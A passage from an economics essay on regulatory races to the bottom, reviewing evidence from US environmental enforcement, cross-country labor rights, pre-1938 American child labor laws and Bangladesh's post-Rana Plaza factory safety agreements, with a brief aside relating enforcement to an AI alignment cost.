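The losses are small in most industries, but officials may think the danger is greater than it is. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) cites a survey of senior officials at American state environmental agencies, in which almost half believed enforcement was an important factor in where companies put new facilities. *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) points out that governments might undercut one another even if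 lower standards attracted no investment, as long as politicians believed they did.

### A race between two governments

In a race to the bottom, governments lower their standards in response to one another until all have lower standards than they would choose together. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, trace the idea to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who outlined it in 1788. According to Graham (1998), in *Environmental Protection & the States*, it was also a powerful argument for national environmental laws in the United States in the early 1970s, because many people thought states would always cut corners to attract business.

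Suppose two neighboring states, East and West, each have factories worth \$50 million a year to them. The residents of each state value its strict waste rules at \$30 million a year. If only one state relaxes its rules, factories worth \$40 million a year move to that state.

| | West is strict | West is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East is strict | East \$80 million, West \$80 million | East \$40 million, West \$90 million |
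| East is lax | East \$90 million, West \$40 million | East \$50 million, West \$50 million |

East gains \$10 million by relaxing its rules, whatever West does, and the same is true of West. So both relax, and each ends up with \$50 million instead of the \$80 million it would have had if both had stayed strict. No factory moves, because neither state is laxer than the other. A national law that kept both states strict, such as the one Congress eventually passed on child labor, would make them better off.

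The states face a dilemma only because the factories that would move are worth more than the rules. If only \$20 million of industry would move, East would lose \$10 million by relaxing its rules, and both states would stay strict. The small effects in most industries therefore suggest that governments usually have little to gain from relaxing their rules, though they have more to gain in an industry as mobile as battery recycling.

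### What can be mistaken for a race

Governments sometimes copy one another for reasons other than attracting industry. A state may adopt its neighbor's inspection program because it seems to work. Voters may also judge their government against a neighboring one, which economists call yardstick competition. Copying can raise standards as easily as lower them, because workers who see better conditions abroad may demand the same at home.

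Standards also differ because people want different things. A poor country may value jobs over clean air and choose lax rules even if no factory could move. Its standard is low, but not below the level it would choose in an agreement with other governments. Differences in standards between countries are therefore poor evidence that governments lower them to attract industry.

A government that wants to attract factories can leave a strict law in place and stop inspecting, and a study that compared only statutes would miss this. But weak enforcement doesn't prove that a government is competing for industry, because it may be unable to pay enough inspectors.

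### How researchers test for a race

Researchers look for a race by estimating whether one government's standard responds to its competitors' standards. Konisky's equation for the American states is typical:

$$E_{it} = \delta \sum_{j \neq i} \omega_{ijt} E_{jt} + \beta X_{it} + s_i + y_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $E_{it}$ is how strict state $i$ is in year $t$. The sum is the average strictness of its competitors, with each competitor $j$ weighted by $\omega_{ijt}$. $X_{it}$ stands for other influences, such as income and unemployment. The term $s_i$ removes lasting differences between states, including differences in what residents want, and $y_t$ removes changes that affect every state in the same year. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains. If $\delta$ is 0.5, a state lowers its standard by half a point when its competitors lower theirs by one point on average.

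Estimating $\delta$ is difficult because Ohio may respond to Indiana while Indiana responds to Ohio. Researchers usually address this by predicting Indiana's standard from characteristics such as its population and income. The method works only if those characteristics don't affect Ohio's standard directly.

A positive $\delta$ could mean that governments follow one another down, up or both, so researchers also check whether governments respond more to cuts than to increases. Suppose a state and its competitors each inspect 20 of every 100 factories. If the state would follow its competitors down to 10 but not up to 30, its behavior fits a race to the bottom. If it would follow them in either direction, it may just be copying them.

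States may still be competing even if they follow their rivals toward both stricter and laxer enforcement. A state that wants to inspect more factories may hold back for fear of losing them, then act once its competitors become stricter. In the example of East and West, each state would like to be strict if the other had to be strict too. A symmetric response is therefore stronger evidence against a one-way slide than against competition itself.

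### Environmental enforcement in the American states

American pollution law is a good place to look for states competing for industry by weakening enforcement. The federal government sets minimum standards that states can't go below, but states do most of the enforcing and can choose to send fewer inspectors. In 2003 state agencies carried out 96 percent of inspections under the Clean Water Act.

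Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to the states they competed with for investment. They followed their competitors both when this should have helped them attract industry and when it should have hurt, which is not the lopsided response that a race to the bottom would produce. Konisky's doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, concludes that competition led some states to weaken their enforcement and others to strengthen it.

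The average could obscure a race among the most vulnerable states, so Konisky also compared states within eight economic regions. He ran six tests, one for inspections and one for penalties under each of the three laws. In three tests, only states with smaller economies responded to their competitors, changing their enforcement by 7 to 14 percent when those competitors changed theirs by 10 percent. In the other three, only states with larger economies responded.

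The results for mobile industry are stronger evidence against a race. If states were competing to keep factories, those whose factories could most easily leave should have responded most to their neighbors. They didn't respond in any of the six tests, while states with less mobile industry responded in five. Fear of losing factories is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that states followed one another.

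Other tests have produced conflicting results on whether states respond to laxer or stricter competitors. In *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, Woods (2006) studied how states enforced surface mining rules. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors' but not when it was laxer, as one would expect in a race to the bottom. Konisky describes a study by Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, who measured strictness by what manufacturers spent on pollution control. They found instead that states responded to competitors that had started out stricter but not to those that had started out laxer.

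Competition may also affect state law. Many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which stop their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. The federal minimum still applies in these states. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, finds that economic competition between states helped to spread these laws.

### Labor rights across countries

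No world government sets minimum standards for countries as Congress does for the states, so a race between countries to lower standards could go further. Davies and Vadlamannati looked for such a race in labor rights, using an index of 37 kinds of violation, mostly of workers' freedom to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. The index covers both missing or limited legal rights and violations of the rights that the law grants. A higher score means stronger rights.

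In their 2011 draft, which covers 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, a country lowered its score by 0.41 points if all the others lowered theirs by one point. The average score was 25.7, and larger economies counted for more in the calculation. A response of this size would enlarge a shock but not produce an endless slide. If a recession led every country to cut its score by one point, each would then cut another 0.41 points in response to the rest, then another 0.17, and so on, for a total of about 1.7 points. (This leaves out effects that build up over several years.)

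The response was clearer in practice than in law. When larger economies were given more weight, countries responded significantly in how they treated workers but not in what their laws required, though other weightings did show some response in law. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments may pass labor laws for appearances and then ignore violations to attract investment. Consistent with this, countries that had ratified two international conventions on union rights had better labor laws but worse practices.

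Competition was also strongest among countries that already had weak standards. For these countries, a typical fall in the others' scores lowered a country's own score by 5.1 percent. Countries with stronger standards showed no significant response in the overall index. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries and reports the same pattern, with a stronger response in enforcement than in law and the strongest response among developing countries with weak standards.

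The evidence for a race to the bottom is weaker than the evidence that governments respond to one another. Davies and Vadlamannati didn't test separately for cuts and increases. They inferred the direction from the decline in labor rights over the period. Their result also depends on treating worldwide changes as a steady trend. When they allowed for a different worldwide change each year, the estimated response became strongly negative. They attribute this to a flaw in that method. A country's own score is left out of the average for its competitors, so countries with strong rights automatically appear to have weaker competitors. This explanation is reasonable, but with only a steady trend in the equation, an event that hurt unions in many countries at once could look like governments responding to one another.

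Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tried to isolate the downward pressure by including only cases in which labor rights had worsened overall among a country's competitors. They identified competitors by what countries exported and how much, so that Cambodia would respond to China more than China would to Cambodia. One sample used the same underlying index of labor rights for 137 countries, and the other used different data for 144 countries up to 2010. Countries did not significantly weaken union rights in response to their competitors in either sample.

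This result conflicts with Davies and Vadlamannati's less than it seems to, because it concerns competition for export markets, while theirs concerns competition for investment. A government might ignore a rival exporter but still offer a multinational a factory site with no unions. We can learn little about wages or workplace safety from either study. Janz and Messerschmidt note that a lack of data on other labor rights has held back research on the race to the bottom. Competition may have a different effect on the rights that cost employers the most.

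### Employment protection and foreign investment

The best evidence of governments competing through written law comes from rules on dismissing workers, such as how much notice and compensation an employer must give. Olney (2010), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, tested whether looser rules attract investment and whether countries undercut one another's rules. The study covered 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and measured investment by the sales of American companies' foreign affiliates.

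Olney found that when a country loosened its employment protection, American investment there increased, and the more mobile kinds of investment responded more. Countries' rules also moved with those of their neighbors. Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, notes that Olney interprets the link between neighbors' rules as competition. Neighbors might also loosen their rules at the same time because they all came to believe that strict rules discouraged hiring. In that case employment protection would fall, but not below the level that the governments would have chosen together.

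In Kamata's own study of 51 countries from 1985 to 2015, loosening employment protection by 1 percent was associated with about 1.2 percent more foreign investment. The relationship held mainly in countries that had joined the OECD by 1985 and may not apply elsewhere. Several earlier studies found no link between labor standards and foreign investment, or found more investment where workers had stronger rights. Strong rights may attract investment by helping to produce a skilled workforce and improving a company's image with its customers.

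Rich countries thus compete by changing their written laws, and poorer ones mainly by enforcing theirs less. A rich country with reliable courts may have to change its labor laws to attract employers, while a country that seldom enforces such laws can leave them as they are. Weak enforcement matters for AI because a law requiring every developer to pay for alignment would make the tax a common cost only if someone checked that developers complied.

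### Why standards rose while trade grew

Critics of the race-to-the-bottom theory point out that most rich countries tightened their environmental and safety standards over the same decades in which trade expanded. This refutes the prediction that open trade lowers every country's standards to those of the least strict, but competition may still keep standards lower than they would otherwise be.

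Suppose a country becomes richer and its residents want the government to raise a safety standard from 50 to 80 on some scale, but the government fears losing factories and stops at 65. Researchers call this a regulatory chill, and it can happen even while standards are rising. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for one by testing whether countries improved their labor practices after their export competitors did, since a competitor's improvement should make it safer for a country to improve its own. They found no sign of a chill, although competition for investment could still cause one.

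In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren model how trade affects labor standards. They assume that people want more protection as they grow richer, much as Shleifer assumes that people want more ethical conduct. Trade raises incomes, so every country in the model sets stricter standards than it would without trade. But when more countries join the world economy, standards may rise or fall, depending on which countries compete with one another. A country could therefore have stricter standards than before it opened to trade and still relax them when a new competitor arrives.

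## Child labor and factory laws in the American states before 1938

Before 1938, a mill in one American state could sell its cloth freely in all the others, but each state set its own minimum working age and maximum hours. Congress twice passed national child labor laws, and the Supreme Court struck down both. Most states strengthened their own laws over these years, so competition does not always lower standards. It did delay some laws, however, and mills in the stricter states eventually lost most of the market.

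### Cotton mills in New England and the South

Much of the dispute concerned cotton mills, whose buyers had little reason to prefer one mill's cloth to another's. Hinrichs (1938), in *Wages in Cotton-Goods Manufacturing*, reports that print cloth sold at an almost uniform price and that, by some accounts, a mill had to match a rival's cut of even a fraction of a cent a yard. A mill that bore a cost alone could therefore expect to pass very little of it on to buyers. Mills did pass on costs that they all paid. When a federal tax on processing cotton ended in January 1936, the price of sheeting fell almost at once by more than 4 cents a pound, which left the mills with about as much per pound as before.

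The table shows how the industry's center shifted. It counts active spindles, the parts of a machine that twist cotton into yarn.

| Year | New England (millions) | Cotton-growing states (millions) | New England's share of the U.S. total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1880 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 81% |
| 1900 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 68% |
| 1910 | 15.7 | 10.5 | 56% |
| 1920 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 52% |
| 1930 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 36% |
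| 1935 | 7.8 | 18.2 | 29% |

For forty years New England's mills lost market share while continuing to grow, because Americans were buying more cotton goods every decade. Demand stopped growing in the 1920s, and New England then lost more than half its active spindles in fifteen years. In 1920 the region's mills would have seemed to be coping well to anyone who judged them by whether they were still in business.

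Few of these mills moved south. *The Causes of Deindustrialization* (2021) explains that competitors with lower costs drove most of them out of business, and that southerners had founded, financed and managed the great majority of those competitors.

Child labor was one of several reasons why southern costs were lower. Children made up about a quarter of the workers in southern mills from 1880 to 1900, according to McHugh's *Child Labor in the Postbellum Southern Cotton Textile Industry*. In 1890 men earned an average of \$245 a year, women \$159 and children \$90. At these wages, replacing every child with a woman on average pay would have raised a southern mill's wage bill by about 10 percent. Assuming wages were a quarter of revenue, giving up child labor would have cost the mill roughly 2.4 percent of revenue, close to the 2 percent that the hypothetical firm paid for its standard.

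The true cost could have been lower, since managers complained that children were careless and destructive, and some said they made more money with older, better-paid workers. It could also have been higher, because mills recruited whole families from poor farms, and parents often insisted on jobs for their children. A mill that turned the children away would have had to offer the parents more. McHugh thinks this is why mills kept hiring children whom their own managers called expensive.

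Working hours probably mattered more. Massachusetts limited women and minors in manufacturing to 58 hours a week in 1892, according to the Samuel Gompers Papers, and later laws cut the limit in stages to 48 hours in 1919. In the year ending July 1923, the average active spindle ran for 2,439 hours in New England and 3,505 in the South. If a spindle cost the same to own in both regions, a New England mill spread its taxes, insurance and depreciation over 30 percent fewer hours. Hinrichs's figures suggest that the typical southern week of 54 hours explains only about a quarter of the gap, and that the rest came from running some southern spindles on a second shift.

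The South had other advantages that no labor law could have removed. Hinrichs mentions a new kind of spindle that needed less skilled workers and suited the coarse yarn that southern mills specialized in. Wright (1981), in *Cheap Labor and Southern Textiles, 1880–1930*, emphasizes the region's growing capital and increasingly experienced workforce. New England's losses are therefore good evidence of what a persistent cost disadvantage does in a market like this, but they greatly overstate the effect of child labor laws alone.

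### Competition as an argument against state laws

Alabama came closest to a textbook race to the bottom. According to Anderson's *Child Labor Legislation in the South*, an 1887 state law set a minimum age of 14 for factory work and limited women and children to eight hours a day. Bunk's *Child Labor In America Is Back In A Big Way* describes the law as weak and unenforceable, but investors still disliked it. The legislature exempted two counties with textile mills in 1889. In December 1894 it repealed the law altogether to attract a large New England company, whose representatives concluded that they had "less to fear here from hostile legislation".

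Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2014) identifies the company as Dwight Manufacturing, of Chicopee, Massachusetts. *A Common Thread*, a history of the company, recounts that Dwight opened its Alabama mill in 1896 and closed its Massachusetts operations in 1927. The mill employed 2,600 people at its height, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Dwight Manufacturing Company*. Dwight might have come to Alabama even if the law had stayed, because it was also trying to escape militant workers and compete with southern mills.

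Mill owners elsewhere used the threat of competition to block laws. In 1905 North Carolina considered raising the minimum working age from 12 to 14 for girls and for children who couldn't read. According to Schuman's *History of child labor in the United States* (2017), the president of the Cotton Manufacturers' Association predicted that a minimum age of 14 would close every mill in the state. The bill received no votes. McHugh adds that southern owners worried less about losing child workers than about setting a precedent for other labor laws, which would narrow the gap between southern and northern costs.

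The prediction was wrong. Southern Textile Bulletin's *Health and Happiness Number* (1923) reports that by 1923 the southern states prohibited factory work under the age of 14, with some exceptions. The Bulletin was a mill owners' paper, and the owners had reason to make the laws sound strict. Despite the laws, the number of active spindles in the cotton-growing states had risen by 55 percent since 1910.

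Even a false prediction could defeat a bill. The federal government argued before the Supreme Court in 1918 that manufacturers were probably wrong to think child labor was cheaper, but that their belief had led states to postpone or relax child labor laws.

### Attempts at a common floor

Reformers began by asking every state to pass the same law. The National Child Labor Committee, founded in 1904, drafted a model bill that set a minimum age of 14 in manufacturing and 16 in mining, limited the working day to eight hours, required proof of age and banned night work. By 1912, Schuman reports, only four states had put it into effect, and eight still allowed children under 14 to do industrial work. Georgia had relied for a time on voluntary agreements among mill owners. None of these arrangements assured a state or a mill that its competitors would follow.

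Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana proposed a federal child labor law in 1906, arguing that even if a dozen states had good laws, businessmen in those states would be at a disadvantage. Ohio banned boys under 16 from the glass industry, while neighboring Pennsylvania and West Virginia did not. Beveridge's bill failed, partly because President Theodore Roosevelt and many others doubted that Congress had the power to pass it.

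Ten years later Congress passed the Keating-Owen Act by 343 votes to 46 in the House and 52 to 12 in the Senate. The act barred a factory's goods from interstate commerce if, within the previous thirty days, the factory had employed children under 14, or had employed those aged 14 and 15 at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. The minimum age for mines was 16. Several states already had stricter laws, so their manufacturers had little to lose. Ten southern Democrats voted against it in the Senate, as did both Republicans from Pennsylvania, which had more working children than all the southern states combined.

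That pattern of votes differs from the example of East and West, in which both states would be better off with a national law. The South was poor and gaining factories, so many of its politicians preferred no common minimum standard. A majority in Congress could overrule them, whereas an agreement among the states would have needed their consent.

The law lasted less than two years. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to block its enforcement. In the Supreme Court case *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the government argued that states were not really free to protect children, because they had repealed laws and defeated bills for fear of interstate competition. A state could perhaps ban child-made goods from its own shops, but its manufacturers would still have to compete with those goods in other states and abroad.

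Five of the nine justices rejected this argument. Justice William Day wrote that Congress had no power to make states use their authority "so as to prevent possible unfair competition". He pointed out that some states had no minimum wage for women, and that nobody thought Congress could exclude their goods for that reason. The majority also distinguished child-made cloth from lottery tickets and impure food, which Congress could ban because the goods themselves did harm. In modern terms, Congress could impose a product standard, which concerns the good itself, but not a process standard, which concerns how a producer makes it.

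Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied in dissent that states could regulate their internal affairs as they liked, but Congress could decide what crossed their borders. He saw no reason why Congress should be able to ban strong drink but not "the product of ruined lives".

Congress tried again in 1919 with a tax of 10 percent on the net profits of factories that employed children under 14 and mines that employed children under 16, as Spartacus Educational's *Child Labor* describes. A mill owed the same tenth of its profits whether it employed one child or a hundred, so the tax strongly deterred mills with few children but only weakly deterred mills that depended on them. At an 8 percent margin, a tenth of profit is 0.8 percent of revenue, so a mill that saved 2.4 percent by using children would have made more by paying the tax and keeping them. The Court struck down the tax in *Bailey v. Drexel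 Furniture* (1922), holding that Congress was using a penalty disguised as a tax to regulate something it had no power over.

The remaining option was to change the Constitution. In 1924 Congress approved an amendment that would have let it "limit, regulate, and prohibit" the labor of anyone under 18. Ratification required 36 of the 48 states, so thirteen could block a common minimum standard. Spartacus Educational puts the number that ratified it at 28. Scientific American's *Attacks on Child Labor Laws Are a Dangerous Throwback to Social Darwinism* describes an advertising campaign in which the editor of the Southern Textile Bulletin claimed that the amendment would stop boys from doing farm work. According to the legal scholar Berger, most historians blame the amendment's defeat on the fear of communism that followed the First World War. Berger adds that opponents also appealed to the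 image of a teenage boy losing his right to work and make his own way. Competition was thus only part of the reason for the defeat.

### The industry codes and the law of 1938

In 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act gave industries nationwide codes on wages, hours and child labor. The cotton textile code cut the typical shift in southern mills from 54 hours a week to 40. Average hourly earnings in the industry rose from 23.1 cents in July 1933 to 36.1 cents in August, according to Hinrichs. These changes would have ruined a mill that made them alone, but the code required all mills to make them at once.

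The Court struck down the act in 1935, but average hourly earnings stayed above their old level, at 36.8 cents in 1936 and 41.3 cents in 1937. The business recovery probably helped keep pay up, since the mills processed more cotton in the year to July 1937 than ever before. A wage floor may also be easier to keep than to establish, because a mill that has already adjusted its prices and working methods gains less by being the first to break it.

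The code did not save the New England mills. Between 1933 and 1938, the number of spindles in place, active or idle, fell by 37 percent in New England and by about 1 percent in the South. Common rules on pay and hours can remove only the cost differences they cover, and these came too late for mills that had spent a decade with little money for new machinery.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 established lasting federal minimum standards for labor. It set the minimum age at 16 for most covered work and 18 for hazardous jobs, introduced a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, and required overtime pay after 44 hours a week. Like the Keating-Owen Act, it barred goods made in violation of its rules from interstate commerce.

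Fred Darby, a Georgia lumber manufacturer, challenged the wage and hour rules, and in 1941 the Court upheld them unanimously. Justice Harlan Stone's opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *U.S. v. Darby*, accepted the competition argument that the majority had rejected in 1918. Stone wrote that Congress could decide that interstate commerce should not be "the instrument of competition in the distribution of goods produced under substandard labor conditions". Such competition spread poor conditions from state to state, he wrote, and damaged businesses that treated their workers better. He dismissed the distinction between harmful and harmless goods as unsupported by the Constitution, and the Court overruled *Hammer v. Dagenhart*.

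### Why most states tightened their laws anyway

Many states restricted child labor before Congress did. According to the economic historian Whaples, twenty-four states had a minimum age for manufacturing work by 1900, and seventeen more adopted one by 1910. In 1900 the minimum was around 14 in the Northeast and upper Midwest, while most of the South had none. Alabama, which had repealed its child labor law to attract a mill, later set a minimum age of 12.

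Several pressures countered the competition among states to keep child labor laws lax. Unions wanted to stop children from undercutting adults' wages, and reformers publicized injuries in mines and factories. The threat of a federal law also helped, as some southern states apparently passed their own laws to discourage Congress from acting. Ohio kept its ban in the glass industry even though boys could legally do the same work across the border, so a laxer neighbor did not always force a state to relax its law.

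Standards rose slowly instead of falling, which looks more like a regulatory chill than a race to the bottom. Massachusetts legislators rejected a 54-hour week for women and minors in 1897, 1898 and 1899, according to the Samuel Gompers Papers, and did not pass it until 1911. Fear of competition from southern mills is a plausible reason for the delay. North Carolina's failed bill of 1905 is a clearer case, because mill owners said openly that a higher minimum age would ruin them.

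### Whether the laws reduced child labor

Stricter laws did not necessarily mean fewer working children. The economist Moehling used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to test whether minimum ages for manufacturing changed the work children did. A minimum age of 14 should affect 13-year-olds but not 14-year-olds, so Moehling compared the gap between the two groups before and after a state adopted a limit, then compared that change with the change in states without one.

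Suppose, as an invented example, that 14-year-olds are 4 percentage points more likely than 13-year-olds to work in factories, and the gap grows to 6 points after a state adopts the age limit. If the gap also grows from 4 to 5.5 points in states without a limit, the law accounts for only half a point of the 2-point increase. Moehling concluded that the limits had "relatively little effect" and contributed little to the long decline in child labor.

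One reason is that employers and parents ignored the laws. Schuman cites federal investigators who found open violations in every state they visited. Maine had only one factory inspector in 1910. In Lawrence, Massachusetts, a man told Camella Teoli's father that for \$4 he could get papers giving her age as 14. She had been at the mill for two weeks when a machine tore off part of her scalp. Where nobody enforced the law, even reputable firms often felt they had to break it to compete.

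Laws worked better when officials could check a child's age or school attendance. Illinois had factory inspectors and truant officers work together from 1903, and most children there stayed in school until they were 14. A fifth of them went to work within a month of turning 14. Between 1910 and 1930, states that required birth registration also had less underage employment than states that did not. Moehling's result therefore applies best to the weakly enforced laws before 1910.

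The share of children aged 10 to 13 with jobs fell from about 16 percent in 1880 to 3 percent in 1930, and most of the decline was on farms, which the factory laws didn't cover. Rising incomes allowed more parents to keep their children in school. Schuman also cites research suggesting that immigrants took jobs children might have done, while new machines reduced the demand for unskilled work and often needed more skill than a child had.

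Technology did not reduce child labor quickly everywhere. Toward the end of the nineteenth century, southern mills wove more of their yarn into cloth, and weaving required stronger, more experienced workers than spinning. In North Carolina in 1909, children were 36 percent of spinners but only 5 percent of weavers. Yet children made up the same share of the southern mill workforce in 1900 as in 1880, perhaps because mills still needed to recruit whole families.

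### Which producers lost and what the federal floor added

If Moehling is right, the age limits cost many manufacturers in strict states little, because they barely changed whom those manufacturers hired. The manufacturers' survival is then weak evidence that firms can afford a binding standard. Limits on hours are a better test, since a spindle produces nothing once it stops at the end of a shift. New England's mills operated under such limits for decades, and over time most of them lost to southern rivals that had longer hours and cheaper labor.

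Some manufacturers adapted. When Massachusetts cut the working week from 56 hours to 54, mill owners in Lawrence ran the machines faster, and their workers went on strike over the speed and the loss of pay. A Connecticut manufacturer who stopped employing 400 children told a reformers' convention that higher productivity and fewer accidents more than made up for the higher wages. Speakers at such a convention were not a random sample, but a 1906 survey found that 63 percent of employers thought children had no value to their industry, so giving up child labor probably cost those employers little.

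Other owners kept a standard only where the law or local conditions forced them to. Schuman cites a study of Alabama that found northern-owned mills employed twice as many children as the other mills there. Dwight survived by opening a southern branch, but its operations in the stricter state closed.

The Fair Labor Standards Act raised the legal standard in most of the country, since only 11 states had a minimum age of 16 when Congress passed it. It did more to keep factories from returning to child labor than to remove children from factory work. Schuman estimates that the law applied to around 6 percent of the about 850,000 children working in 1938, or roughly 51,000. Most of the others worked on farms, in the streets or in local services.

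States have begun loosening their child labor laws again in the 2020s. Wikipedia's *Child labor in the United States* reports a large rise in child labor in industries such as meatpacking and says that several states have proposed or enacted measures to make hiring children easier. *Time* warns that these changes could undermine the federal law. A state can't lower the federal minimum age, but it can make violations harder to detect, for example by no longer checking young workers' ages.

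Employers' need for workers seems to explain these changes better than competition between states does. Many states also lowered their minimum ages temporarily during the Second World War, when factories were short of labor. When workers are scarce, a firm loses more by refusing to hire children, even if its rivals all follow the same rule.

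## Safety standards in Bangladesh's garment factories after Rana Plaza

After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, nearly 250 Western clothing companies promised to stop buying from any Bangladeshi supplier that refused to make its factory safe. Many of the country's garment factories thus got a common safety standard from their customers, whereas American cotton mills had got common rules on hours and child labor from Congress.

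Few of these suppliers had a brand or a patent to protect them, and opening a factory took little more than some sewing machines and a rented building. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) cites an estimate that the average supplier's margin was 6.6 percent in 2012. It also reports that the real price of US clothing imports fell by 48 percent between 1989 and 2010. These conditions make Bangladesh a good place to test the hopeful argument's premise about real competition.

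### The collapse and the two agreements

Rana Plaza was an eight-story building on the outskirts of Dhaka with five garment factories inside. Its top four floors were illegal. On April 23, 2013, workers noticed deep cracks in the walls and pillars. An engineer declared the building unsafe and the police ordered everyone out, but the owner insisted nothing was wrong. Factory managers told their workers to come back the next day or risk losing their jobs. The next morning the power failed and heavy diesel generators started up on the upper floors. Their vibrations brought the building down, killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500.

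The factories in Rana Plaza had made clothes for Benetton, Primark, Walmart and other Western companies. Primark's head of ethical trade said that the company had never thought of a building's structure as a risk. The collapse made that risk hard to overlook, and within weeks several large European brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Accord was a binding contract with two international unions, and 220 companies eventually joined.

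Most American retailers refused to sign the Accord because they feared open-ended legal liability. Walmart, Gap and others formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members, weaker legal obligations and no unions on its board. In practice, the two programs worked similarly. By 2018, the Accord supervised 1,631 active factories and the Alliance supervised 666.

As Shleifer would expect, the pressure worked on companies with reputations to protect, such as Primark. Those brands then pressured factories that protesters could not have reached themselves.

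### How the Accord enforced repairs

Each brand first gave the Accord a list of its supplier factories. Engineers inspected them for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and found an average of 64 problems per factory. In 97 percent of the factories, workers had no safe way out during a fire, often because of locked gates or stacked boxes.

The owner then had to agree to a repair plan with deadlines. The Accord published each factory's plan and its progress on each repair under the factory's name, so unions and campaigners could see which factories were behind. Anner (2018) considers this openness crucial in *Binding Power*, because most earlier inspection schemes had kept factories' names or detailed results private. Engineers returned to check the work, and workers could complain to the Accord confidentially. In several cases, the Accord made factories rehire workers they had fired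 for serving on a safety committee or for union activity.

An owner who still didn't make the repairs lost the orders of every member brand. If a factory that sold equally to five brands refused to install a fire alarm, losing one brand would cut its sales by a fifth, and it might find another buyer, but losing all five would leave it with no sales. The rule also protected a brand that dropped an unsafe factory, since no other member could buy cheaper clothes there. The members' suppliers in Bangladesh all had to bear the cost of safety, though factories in other countries still escaped it.

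By early 2018 the Accord had cut off 96 factories and the Alliance 168. Some found customers in Bangladesh, elsewhere in Asia or in Russia, and others made repairs and were readmitted. One family firm, Sidko, lost its Accord business in 2016 after spending more than \$100,000 on upgrades. A co-owner complained that the inspectors kept changing their demands, but the family later built a new factory with modern safety equipment.

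The Accord could also be enforced against the brands. It required them to agree on terms with their suppliers that made repairs financially feasible, and either the unions or the brands could take a dispute to binding arbitration. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing both of letting suppliers miss deadlines and of failing to make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims. Both brands settled within five months, one for \$2.3 million, so the tribunal never decided how much a brand owed its suppliers.

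### What the repairs cost and how many factories finished

The Accord put the average cost of repairs at roughly \$250,000 a factory, and the Alliance at \$250,000 to \$350,000. Some very large factories spent more than \$1 million. Barrett and colleagues estimate that suppliers to both groups had spent about \$900 million by 2018, although the Accord's average implies a total closer to \$700 million.

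Either total, spread over five years, is around half a percent of Bangladesh's annual garment sales of \$28 billion. The covered factories made only part of those sales. If they made half, the repairs cost them between 1 and 1.3 percent of revenue, or about a fifth of their profit at a 6 percent margin. That is more than the average American manufacturer spent on pollution control, but much less than the Clean Air Act cost plants in the counties with the strictest rules.

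Small factories bore a heavier burden than the averages suggest, because much of the cost didn't depend on a factory's sales. At a 6 percent margin, \$250,000 is about eleven weeks' profit for a factory with sales of \$20 million a year, but more than four years' profit for one with sales of \$1 million. Small factories needed less equipment, but not proportionately less. An engineer estimated that fire and electrical repairs alone would cost \$130,000 at a workshop with 150 employees.

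Suppliers paid for most of the repairs. Alliance members offered up to \$100 million in loans, guarantees and other help, and Walmart alone offered \$50 million in guarantees, but few suppliers used them. The Accord arranged help from buyers for only about 100 factories. The brands paid for the inspections. The Accord's budget was about \$11 million a year, an average of \$50,000 per member company.

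By 2018, the Accord's factories had fixed 85 percent of the problems that inspectors had found, and the Alliance's had fixed 88 percent. But only 127 of the Accord's factories, or 8 percent, had completed every repair on their original list, compared with about half of the Alliance's.

| Problem found by the Accord | Share of affected factories that had fixed it by 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| Lockable gates on exits | 96% |
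| Dust on electrical equipment | 96% |
| Deficient circuit breakers | 82% |
| No plan for limiting the weight on floors | 66% |
| Building vulnerable to strong winds | 56% |
| Inadequate fire detection and alarms | 41% |

Some repairs cost almost nothing, such as taking a gate off its hinges, but fire alarms had to be imported and a weak building could need new supports. A factory could so stay in the program for years while leaving some of the most expensive work undone. Repairs were also harder because about 40 percent of factories shared their buildings with other tenants, and landlords often refused to pay for improvements.

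Factories did even less when they didn't risk losing Western orders. The Bangladeshi government was following up on 754 factories that supplied neither group's members. By February 2018 only 14 percent of them had completed more than half of their repairs, and 3 percent had finished. These factories may also have had less money, so the threat of losing orders probably explains only part of the difference.

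Serious accidents became rarer. Barrett and colleagues counted 17 accidents in 2013 that killed at least five people or injured at least ten, and between two and five in each of the next four years. More than 500 workers had died in fires and collapses between 2005 and 2012. After 2013 the annual number of deaths stayed well below 30. Disasters like Rana Plaza are rare even in a dangerous industry, so four years without one is only modest evidence that factories became safer, but the decline in smaller accidents also suggests that they did. The programs still missed some dangers. In July 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 workers at a factory in the Accord, which didn't inspect boilers at the time.

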